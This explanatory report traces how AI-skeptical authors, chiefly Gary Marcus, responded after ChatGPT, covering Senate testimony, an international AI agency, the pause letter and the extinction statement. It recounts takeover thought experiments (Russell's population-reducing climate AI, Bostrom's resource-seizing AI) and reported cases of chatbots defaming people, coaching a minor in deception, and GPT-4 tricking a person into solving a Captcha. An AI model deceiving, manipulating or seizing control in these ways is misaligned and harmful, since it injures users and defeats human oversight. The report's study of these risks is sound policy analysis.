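# What the skeptical AI authors of 2018–2019 did and said after ChatGPT

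## The four authors and what their books said about superintelligence

In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Enlightenment Now*, and the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee published *AI Superpowers*. In 2019 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*. All five writers told general readers that superintelligent machines were a distant prospect, or that people who feared them were worrying about the wrong thing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Marcus campaigned for regulation, Lee founded an AI company, and Pinker kept attacking predictions of doom. Mitchell argued publicly that AI did not threaten human existence, and she tested what the new systems understood.

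Janelle Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019) was also skeptical, but this report follows Pinker, Lee, Mitchell and Marcus because they left a much fuller public record afterwards.

### The terms, and the argument the authors were answering

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, which engineers tune on examples instead of writing rules. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scaling means improving a model by using more data, computing power and a larger network.

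Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though definitions differ. Superintelligence goes well beyond that. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A capability skeptic doubts that current methods will reach general human-level ability soon, whatever their view of the risks.

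Bostrom had set out the case for alarm in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell extended it in *Human Compatible* (2019). In Mitchell's account of their reasoning, a machine with general human intelligence would soon surpass that level, because it could quickly read everything ever written and use what it learned to increase its own abilities. If its makers had given it the wrong objective, they would then face a machine cleverer than themselves. Russell's example was a climate control system that must restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. On this reasoning, so much is at stake that even a small chance of such a machine in the foreseeable future would justify preparing now.

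### The four books

Pinker is an experimental psychologist at Harvard known for his books on language and the mind. *Enlightenment Now* defends progress with statistics about longer lives and less violence, and it includes AI among several threats to that progress that Pinker considers dubious. In *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from the book for Popular Science, he traced the fear of a machine takeover to two mistakes. The first is to confuse intelligence with motivation. Pinker argued that people combine cleverness with a wish to dominate because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed system need not share that wish. The second is to treat intelligence as a single substance that a machine could possess in unlimited amounts. Pinker saw it as a collection of skills, each dependent on knowledge gathered from the world one domain at a time, so he judged the concept of AGI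 "barely coherent".

Lee earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1988, held senior posts at Apple and Microsoft, ran Google in China and founded the investment firm Sinovation Ventures in 2009. His most publicized thesis, as *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) summarizes it, was that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Lee gave superintelligence much less weight. AI and Faith's review of the book, *AI Superpowers*, includes a passage in which he saw no known algorithm for AGI and no clear engineering route to it, and put it "many decades, if not centuries" away. The threat he took seriously was economic. Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract* quotes his estimate that within 15 years AI would be technically able to replace 40 to 50 percent of jobs in the United States, and his fear of "tremendous social disorder and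 political collapse" from unemployment and inequality.

Mitchell was a professor at Portland State University and also held a post at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems. Her book explains how AI systems work and where they break. In one story, retold in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, a student seemed to have trained a network to recognize photographs of animals, but it had learned to spot the blurry backgrounds that nature photographs often have. Mitchell thought general AI was "many decades, if not centuries" away, the same words Lee used. She also thought Bostrom and Russell had imagined an implausible mind, one that combined more social skill and wisdom than any person with the speed and precision of a computer, yet had no common sense.

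Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Davis, at the same university, specialized in commonsense reasoning by computers. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, they said that deep learning does well on narrow tasks with enormous amounts of data but would not lead to human-level AI. They said human-level AI would need some built-in knowledge of time, space and causality, and an ability to reason explicitly about concepts. They treated fear of superintelligence as premature. In *AI's Trust Problem*, Turck cited a passage in which they said that robots still struggled to turn doorknobs, and compared people who feared superintelligence to people in the fourteenth century worrying about traffic accidents when better hygiene would have done them more good.

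### Four separate claims

These positions contain at least four distinct claims, and not every author held all of them.

The authors came closest to agreement on the weakness of existing AI. Pinker called each system an "idiot savant", and Lee, in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, described the technology as "just a really smart pattern recognizer". But they drew different conclusions. Lee thought the age of discovery was over and that data, capital and hard work would now turn pattern recognition into mass automation, putting about half the world's jobs in danger. Marcus and Davis thought that researchers who stuck to the same methods would never get machines to understand what they read. Pinker expected jobs to disappear slowly, arguing that driving a car is an easier engineering problem than unloading a dishwasher. The weakness of AI was not a complete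 reason for calm, even among these authors, because a narrow system can still do a great deal of economic damage.

Lee was the most specific about timing. He wrote on Sinovation Ventures' website that the necessary breakthroughs were unlikely for a hundred years, if ever. In *The Art of AI*, an interview with Project Syndicate from the start of 2020, he said AI still lacked learning across many domains, natural language understanding, commonsense reasoning, planning, and learning from a small number of examples. He added that he could not guarantee scientists would fail to achieve these. The list is more useful than the date because later readers can check each item.

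Marcus had earlier given a shorter timeline than Lee or Mitchell. According to 33rd Square's *Artificial Intelligence* (2013), he predicted in the *New Yorker* that smarter-than-human AI would arrive before the end of the century, and thought the prospect worth worrying about. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet* (2014), he granted that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had a point about the danger to humanity, but thought it was many decades away. Pinker gave no date. On his view, "human-level intelligence" is not a single quantity, so the question of when a machine will exceed it has no answer. He nevertheless wrote, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, that current systems were "nowhere near achieving general intelligence", and questioned in parentheses whether the concept made sense.

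The claim that intelligent machines would not seek power is mainly Pinker's. Mitchell reached a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. Pinker held that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", so a brilliant machine could have any goal or none. Mitchell thought a machine's goals would develop together with the rest of its intelligence, through life in human society, and that common sense and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She admitted she could not prove that general intelligence is inseparable from human limitations. If Pinker is right about goals, her reassurance fails, because a machine could be highly intelligent and lack human values.

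Pinker's argument also has a gap, because Bostrom's machine does not need a lust for domination to be dangerous. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book, retells the case of an AI that only wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and seizes the resources of the earth and then the galaxy for computing power. Pinker knew of such cases and called them "self-refuting". He argued that they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet too dim to grasp what its makers meant. He also pointed out that a machine would need human cooperation to get chips, power and robots, and would otherwise be "an impotent brain in a vat". The point about misunderstanding is a fair reply to stories in which a machine takes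 an order too literally, but it does not cover a machine that understands the order and has some other goal. By Pinker's own distinction between thinking and wanting, a machine could know what people want without wanting it too.

Davis did address that gap in his review. He wrote that if an AI can understand human morality, it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. He suggested instructing it to do nothing that a chosen set of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of, and fitting it with an off switch it could not reach. Yet he also called general AI "potentially dangerous" and had no objection to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence. Marcus, whom Davis thanked for comments on the review, said in PBS's *In conversation with Gary Marcus on robots and Spike Jonze’s Her* that nobody had a proof that machines would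 stay under control, and he wanted investment in safety "sooner rather than later". According to the publisher's description of Marcus and Davis's *Rebooting AI*, there will be no need to worry about machine overlords "if we are wise along the way".

Lee hardly took part in this dispute. In *I disagree with Elon Musk's "AI will destroy humanity"*, he called AI "just a tool" and said talk of extinction had no basis in engineering. His judgment was about the machines of the time and leaves open how a superintelligent one would behave.

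All of them ranked other problems above superintelligence. Pinker named nuclear war and climate change as serious global challenges and treated unemployment from automation as a mundane policy matter. Lee saw unemployment as the real crisis, because people would lose their sense of purpose along with their wages. Mitchell's book, as excerpted in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, cites the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who said the real trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that they worried about criminals, authoritarian governments, biased systems and people trusting AI too much. They worried most that AI's potential for good would go unrealized, partly because the public would become afraid of it.

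| | Existing AI is weak | Superintelligence is far off | Intelligent machines would not seek power | Other problems matter more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Yes | Gave no date; doubted the concept | Yes, central to his case | Yes: nuclear war, climate change |
| Lee | Yes, but able to replace many workers | Yes: "many decades, if not centuries" | Did not argue it | Yes: unemployment, inequality, loss of purpose |
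| Mitchell | Yes | Yes: "many decades, if not centuries" | In part: values would develop with intelligence | Yes: reliance on machines that lack understanding |
| Marcus and Davis | Yes, and deep learning alone will not fix it | Yes, though Marcus had expected it this century | Only if people build and govern AI wisely | Yes: misuse, misplaced trust, unrealized benefits |

Rapid progress would challenge some of these claims more than others. Lee was calm about superintelligence almost entirely because the necessary breakthroughs were missing, so he had the most reason to reconsider if they came. Pinker's argument about motives does not depend on timing. Faster progress would leave less time to meet the condition Marcus and Davis set. None of the claims about timing refutes Bostrom's point that a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify early work. Mitchell came closest to answering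 it when she wrote that, without more insight into intelligence, speculation about aligning a superintelligence "cannot serve as a basis" for real-world policy.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web on 30 November 2022. Language models were not new, and the argument over scaling was already heated. In his 2023 slide deck *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, Marcus recalled that "Scale is all you need" had become a slogan during 2022, that AGI seemed imminent to many, and that by May mocking the skeptics had become a meme. In March 2022, he had published his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

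ChatGPT let anyone with a browser try such a model in plain language on almost any subject. The same program could draft a letter, summarize an article, translate a paragraph or write code, although its makers had not built a separate system for each task. In 2018 Pinker had described AI programs as having "little ability to leap to problems" outside their original purpose. That description fitted the photo-captioning and game-playing systems he had in mind much better than it fitted ChatGPT. Several of the breakthroughs Lee had listed as missing, especially natural language, also began to look less remote. TIME's *Kai-Fu Lee* says he had not been sure he would see this moment. In 2023 he founded the company 01.AI.

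The complaint about reliability held up better after the change. Marcus granted in the same slides that LLMs had "real and immediate applications", but said that they often hallucinated, producing fluent falsehoods, and contradicted their own training data. He also noted that people had begun to worry publicly about language models by the end of 2022. Within months that worry was being raised in legislatures, and the four authors had to apply arguments about hypothetical machines to products already in use.

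### Timeline

- **March 2022:** Marcus publishes "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT
- **2023:** Lee founds 01.AI
- **March 2023:** the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter
- **16 May 2023:** Marcus testifies before the US Senate
- **30 May 2023:** the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement
- **June 2023:** Mitchell takes part in the Munk debate
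- **September 2024:** Marcus publishes *Taming Silicon Valley*
- **2023 to 2026:** Mitchell's work on machine understanding, Pinker's case against predictions of doom, and the fights over AI regulation

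## Gary Marcus's Senate testimony and his proposal for an international AI agency

Marcus first called for an international AI institution in 2017, when his complaint was that AI was too weak. That June he spoke in Geneva at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event. According to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), he told the audience that "strong" AI was much further off than many people believed, and that perhaps no existing approach to research could get there efficiently. He said companies wanted to sell the latest breakthrough and research labs worked too separately. He pointed to CERN, the nearby European particle physics laboratory, where thousands of researchers from more than 20 countries work on problems too large for any one lab.

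He made the case at more length that July in a New York Times op-ed, which Asharq Al-Awsat republished. His example was teaching a computer to read. That would take advances in parsing sentences, connecting their content with other knowledge, and working out what the writer had left unsaid. He thought each was a lifetime's work for a university lab. Google and Facebook had the money, he argued, but they focused on narrow problems such as placing advertisements because they had to report results every quarter. He called OpenAI, with about 50 staff, "tiny by comparison" with CERN. Marcus wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with results that would be a public good.

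Companies went on to do much of this without an institution like CERN. Marcus had written that deep learning systems could not read a story and summarize its meaning when told to. Five years later ChatGPT did this for anyone who asked, whether or not it understood the story. His worry about ownership held up better. He had told the Geneva summit that AI was on course to belong to "one corporation or eight individuals or something like that", and a handful of companies came to control the leading systems.

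### The agency that Marcus and Reuel proposed

By April 2023 Marcus had a different reason for wanting an institution. Millions of people were using language models that he considered unreliable, and governments were responding separately. He made his case in a TED talk and in an Economist article, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* (Marcus and Reuel, 2023), written with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. Marcus and Reuel counted 37 regulations mentioning AI that countries had passed in the previous year, and noted that Italy had banned ChatGPT. They thought a patchwork of national rules would leave gaps in public protection and force companies to build a different model for each jurisdiction.

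Their remedy was an International Agency for AI, which they described as "global, neutral, non-profit". It would work on policy and technical tools together. For example, an employer might ask ChatGPT to judge a job candidate from their file, although nobody could ensure that the answer was unbiased. The agency would decide what to do about such uses and develop ways to audit them. On misinformation, it would consider penalties for spreading falsehoods on a large scale and build tools to measure how much misinformation there was, how fast it was growing and how much came from AI. It would also keep experts on call for surprises such as AutoGPT, a new program that let amateurs chain language models together to pursue a goal.

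Governments, large technology companies, nonprofits, academics and the wider public would take part in the agency. Neutrality was the least developed part of the plan. Marcus and Reuel relied on nonprofit status and broad membership to keep the agency neutral, and they argued that detection tools needed independent funding because companies might have little commercial reason to build them. They did not say who would appoint the agency's leaders, how members would vote, or what share of the budget could come from technology companies. They also wrote that no solution would succeed without those companies' support, which would give the companies considerable leverage over the agency.

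The article's main precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute 81 countries approved unanimously. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites, checks each country's accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and can report violators to the UN Security Council. By contrast, CERN's member states pay for shared equipment and its scientists publish their findings, but it has no authority over physicists elsewhere. Willing countries can set up a research laboratory by themselves, but an inspectorate is of little use unless the countries that worry the others let the inspectors in. Marcus and Reuel also mentioned a softer model, the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members write their own laws but take its advice, and they left the choice open.

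### The hearing of 16 May 2023

A month later, Marcus testified under oath before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had delivered in his voice. Marcus testified alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. TechCrunch reported that the session lasted more than three hours and that the senators focused on Altman.

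In his opening statement, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Marcus called the new systems "bulls in a china shop", powerful and difficult to control. He warned that they would let outsiders influence elections with persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale. He said one chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another system had coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on deceiving her parents so that she could go away with a 31-year-old man. A third seemed to have played a role in a user's decision to commit suicide. A lawyer had told Marcus that defendants were starting to dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated, so convincing fakes were already doing damage even where nobody had used one.

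None of these cases required a highly intelligent machine. Marcus told the senators that AGI was not close, perhaps 50 years away, and that people would look back on the AI of 2023 as unreliable and poor at planning. He mentioned long-term risks only briefly, adding that "I don't think that's where we are right now". He asked for strict regulation while keeping his low opinion of the technology. He said a company's conduct had changed his mind about the urgency. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, urged a New York Times reporter to get a divorce. Companies had withdrawn earlier chatbots after similar embarrassments, but Microsoft kept this one running. Marcus, who had been writing mainly about technical questions, turned to policy.

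Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Marcus first asked for a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. If a company was going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He then asked for a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could order them withdrawn, and for research funding to make AI more trustworthy instead of merely bigger. He also told Senator Dick Durbin that the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organization for AI, because there were too many risks and the field moved too fast for existing agencies working separately. In his opening statement, he had also proposed the global body, which he now described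 as something like CERN but "focused on AI safety rather than high energy physics".

Marcus was much less definite about how the agency would work. Durbin, who took CERN to be an "international arbiter of nuclear research", asked how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly. Marcus said the question was "probably over my pay grade". He thought, though, that companies might welcome one set of rules because training a separate model for each country would be expensive. Senator Chris Coons suggested another precedent, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a common account of the science and leaves policy to them. He asked which organization should convene the discussion. Marcus named the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, and said he was not qualified to pick the right model.

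Earlier, right after Marcus answered Durbin, Altman had asked to speak and told the senators, "I want to echo support for what Mr. Marcus said." He said the United States should act first but that something global was also needed, and he cited the IAEA as proof that countries had managed it before. Marcus recalled in *Two Models of AI Oversight*, written a few weeks later, that Altman had told him before the session that he liked the idea. Marcus had answered, "Terrific, you should tell the Senate", but hadn't expected him to do it.

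Altman and Marcus agreed on less than this exchange suggested. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised China, Altman said that a world organization was not necessary, provided that some set of controls had global effect. The two men also differed on which systems to regulate. Altman wanted licenses for models above a threshold of capability or computing power, and he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". Marcus wanted a review whenever a company released a product to a huge number of people, however limited its abilities, so his rule would have covered ChatGPT as it stood. Montgomery opposed both proposals at first. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, and she told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary, although she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for one.

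### The written answers

Marcus added some detail to his domestic plan on 13 June, in written replies to the senators' further questions. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) compares a large release to a clinical trial. The company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the product was safe enough, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. A small research release would need little more than registration. He thought fleets of driverless cars and robots would raise the same questions, and he offered the FDA's organization chart as a starting point, with separate directors for different kinds of AI or different dangers.

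Licensing would also help investigators trace harm to its source. Marcus wanted every deployed generative system to have a license and a watermark, an identifying mark in its output. Companies would then be liable for some harms they caused indirectly, such as when criminals used their tools to run bot armies. Auditors with government backing to make companies comply would check products after release for bias and medical misinformation. On copyright, he proposed that developers train only on work whose owners had opted in. After perhaps three years, systems without a way to identify and pay their sources would lose legal access to copyrighted material. Inspectors could ask whether a particular artwork was in a system's training data, and the companies would pay for the inspections.

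Marcus gave the global agency a single line in his list of recommendations, as something to work toward "to coordinate international policy". It was still an aspiration, while his domestic proposals were detailed enough for a senator to begin drafting a bill.

### Objections and replies

When Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus himself raised one of the main objections, regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to regulate it. He said that rules might look strict but achieve nothing, and burden small companies so heavily that only the big ones could comply. Senator Josh Hawley thought American agencies were usually captured and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available but said that they could take a decade and that existing law did not clearly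 cover problems such as mass-produced misinformation. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that companies would "run circles" around any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

Weeks afterwards Marcus wrote that he was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture, after seeing governments meet technology executives with almost no scientists present. He believed Altman was at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but thought this mattered little because Microsoft could reportedly do as it liked with OpenAI's models. He wanted independent scientists, ethicists and civil society groups included in the discussions, and outsiders to carry out the audits. This would help, but it does not settle Blumenthal's point about money, and independent experts can be outvoted or ignored. Marcus wrote that the outcome would depend on whether governments stood up to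 the companies.

Critics of regulation feared that an agency would have too much power. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned that a government could monitor how people used AI and punish unapproved uses. Marcus and Reuel had not proposed anything that broad, but they did want the agency to consider penalties for large-scale misinformation, and someone would have to decide what counted as misinformation. The objection is much weaker against safety testing, which does not require officials to judge whether a political statement is true.

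Rivalry between great powers was a harder objection to answer. Graham said that without doing something about China "you'll never quite get this right", and Blumenthal warned that adversaries would not wait. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, replied that research should continue to keep pace with foreign rivals, and that restrictions should apply to deployment at massive scale. A company might release a system to a million or ten million people and fix the problems it found before releasing the system to a hundred million. That policy is reasonable for consumer products, since a country loses little in a technological race by testing its chatbots first, but it would not restrain a government that built a dangerous system for its military or intelligence service and never released it.

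Compliance would be harder to verify for AI than for nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium, and enriching it takes specialized plants, whereas a trained model is a file that can be copied. Altman pointed to the hardware, since training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, few companies can supply them, and the United States has power over those companies. Marcus concentrated on what inspectors would examine. He wanted an enforcement body with access to the models and their training data, because without it nobody can tell whether a model has solved a new problem or reproduced an answer from the data. A company that needs approval to sell a product has a reason to grant that access, but a secret project has no such reason to reveal itself, and Marcus did not explain how his agency would find one.

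*Panellists At UN* (Kenny, 2017) reported that Robert Opp of the World Food Programme asked at the 2017 summit who would pay for a CERN for AI. Stuart Russell answered that it would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed. By the Senate hearing, that answer was out of date. Altman told the senators that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required. A public laboratory would need a lot of computing power even to study such models properly.

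### What governments had built by late 2026

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called for both a CERN and an IAEA for AI, which delighted Marcus. Shortly before Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Marcus complained that its agenda focused too heavily on machines escaping human control. In *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, he called that a legitimate worry but wanted equal attention to what criminals and terrorists could do with existing models. He also restated the case for a shared laboratory, writing that although every large company was working on safety, nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to the facts or resist users who tried to persuade it to break its rules.

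At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to evaluate them. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of such institutes, which did not include China, to share methods and run joint tests. The institutes did some of the technical work that Marcus and Reuel had in mind, but they were national, and the British and American ones relied largely on agreements with companies to see models before release. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

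Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. None of the summits created a permanent organization with authority over governments or companies.

The UN went furthest toward a permanent structure. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. It scheduled the first full dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the AI for Good summit, where Marcus had cited CERN as a model in 2017. The panel is much closer to the climate body that Coons had suggested than to either of Marcus's models. Its reports may not prescribe policy, and its mandate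 excludes military AI.

The United States did not provide the leadership that both Marcus and Altman had counted on. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Two months earlier, China had proposed its own world AI cooperation organization. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, with the United States voting against the appointment.

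| Function Marcus wanted | Who performed it by late 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scientific advice | The UN panel and national institutes | A right to see companies' models and data |
| Coordination of national policies | The UN dialogue and the summits | Power to make binding rules |
| Safety review before mass release | National institutes, largely by agreement with companies | An international duty to pass a review |
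| Monitoring and recall after release | The European Union, within its own market | Any authority with worldwide reach |
| Joint research on CERN's scale | No one; institutes ran smaller joint projects | A shared laboratory and a budget for computing |
| Inspection of the kind the IAEA carries out | No one | A treaty that lets inspectors in |

Rivalry between the United States and China better explains why there is no international agency to inspect AI than why there is no international laboratory to study it. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 without asking the United States or the Soviet Union to join, and a similar group could fund AI safety research today. The group would still have to answer Opp's question about who pays, and the research would cost far more than Marcus and Russell imagined in 2017.

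## Why Marcus signed the pause letter but disputed the extinction warning

Seven weeks before he testified to the Senate, Marcus signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. He did not sign a much shorter statement at the end of May 2023 warning that AI could cause human extinction. He made both decisions because he feared the wide use of unreliable machines but doubted that any machine would soon be able to kill everyone.

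### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose one if the developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance, so that any system following the rules was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

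The letter's case for a pause rested on both present and future dangers. Its questions included whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its footnotes cited Bostrom and Russell on superintelligence, as well as a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models. People with very different fears could sign the letter because it covered both kinds of danger.

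Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories to the pause letter on 29 March. They included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute listed Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and deep learning pioneer, first among the letter's prominent supporters. The number of signatories eventually passed 31,000.

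Marcus did not help draft the pause letter. The day it came out, he wondered what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4" and how anyone could tell, since OpenAI had not published the model's architecture or training data. He signed because he supported the letter's spirit, which he took to be caution until people better understood the risks and benefits.

### Marcus's argument for slowing down

Marcus had already proposed a pause in February 2023, soon after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, made headlines. In *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, recalled that Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 when it began producing racist abuse. In 2023 Microsoft was competing with Google for a huge market and had much more reason to keep going. Marcus and Rempel Garner also listed early signs of disruption. A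 science fiction publisher had stopped taking submissions because it could not cope with machine-written stories, and several Wall Street banks had barred their staff from using ChatGPT.

They rejected leaving the companies alone, because social media companies had often disregarded the consequences of their products. They also rejected a ban on AI research, because it could prevent advances in science and medicine. As a compromise, they proposed letting research continue under rules while governments paused large-scale deployment, such as the release of an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people. They based the proposal on drug testing, a model Marcus later recommended again to the Senate. As an example of weak oversight, they cited thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

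A month later, just before the pause letter became public, Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, explained why a critic of language models would be so worried about them. His argument has four steps:

1. A system does not have to be intelligent to be dangerous. People of ordinary ability have done enormous damage throughout history, and "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". What matters most is power, which in practice often means access.
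2. Current language models are unreliable. They make things up, and their makers have only loose control over what they do.
3. The models are no longer a laboratory curiosity. Huge numbers of people use them, and criminals have noticed them.
4. Companies are connecting them to the outside world. Adept, a startup, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate other software. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

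Marcus called the resulting danger "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, to distinguish it from the risk of superintelligent machines beyond human control. He cited a new report in which Europol, the European police agency, expected criminals to use language models to commit fraud faster and more convincingly, impersonate people and get help with terrorism. He thought terrorism and propaganda aided by language models could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than the COVID-19 virus.

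The argument does not depend on a forecast about AGI. In the same post, Marcus said that his beliefs had not changed and repeated that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, a phrase he shared with the computer scientist Yann LeCun. But he fully agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He explained that a figure of 1 percent he had posted on Twitter was only a thought experiment, but that the risk was "not 0%." He wanted people to treat language models as a dress rehearsal for later systems that might be even harder to control.

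Marcus's reasons for signing fit his own February proposal better than the letter, because he was worried about deployment and access and the letter asked for a pause in training. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) confirmed that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so Bing and GPT-4, the two examples of mediocre AI that Marcus gave, would have stayed in use. According to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), he signed because of misinformation and feared that digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". Six months without a successor to GPT-4 would have done little to prevent this. The letter's other requests, especially auditing, watermarks and liability, were much closer to what he wanted.

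### Criticism of the letter and his replies

Many critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, they accused the institute of prioritizing imagined apocalypses over more immediate concerns. VentureBeat reported a similar complaint that alarm over hypothetical dangers was misinforming people about actual ones. It also reported an objection that a pause was unrealistic. Before the letter's release, a colleague had asked Marcus whether it would create unjustified fears of imminent superintelligence.

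In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus replied that people should judge the letter by its contents, not its sponsor or Musk's motives. He thought the real news was that he and Bengio, who had clashed in a well-known 2019 debate, now shared a concern. He pointed out that the letter left most AI research alone and asked for more work on safety, and he complained that most critics had proposed no alternative. He agreed that the letter was "hypey" but did not think this weakened the case for restraining systems that companies were releasing at unprecedented scale.

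That concession matters more than Marcus allowed, because a rule that applies only to models more powerful than GPT-4 implies that the danger comes from greater capability. Marcus held nearly the opposite view. He thought that GPT-4 was already dangerous and that its main fault was unreliability.

Others asked why anyone should pause a technology as weak as Marcus said it was. He answered that weakness is part of the danger once people rely on a system or give it access to other systems. One of his readers pointed to the Morris worm of 1988, an unremarkable piece of code that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. The comparison supports Marcus's main point, but it is an argument for controlling what programs can reach and does not show that anyone should stop writing them.

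The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) attacked the letter's condition that developers build powerful AI systems only when confident that the effects would be positive. The magazine considered this a demand for nearly perfect foresight. The drug-trial model is less vulnerable to this criticism because regulators approve a medicine on trial evidence and can withdraw it later, though someone must still decide how much evidence is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI extinction risk, thought the letter's demands were far too weak. He wanted to shut down all development of powerful AI systems, and wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

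### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside work on pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns and to show how many already did. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

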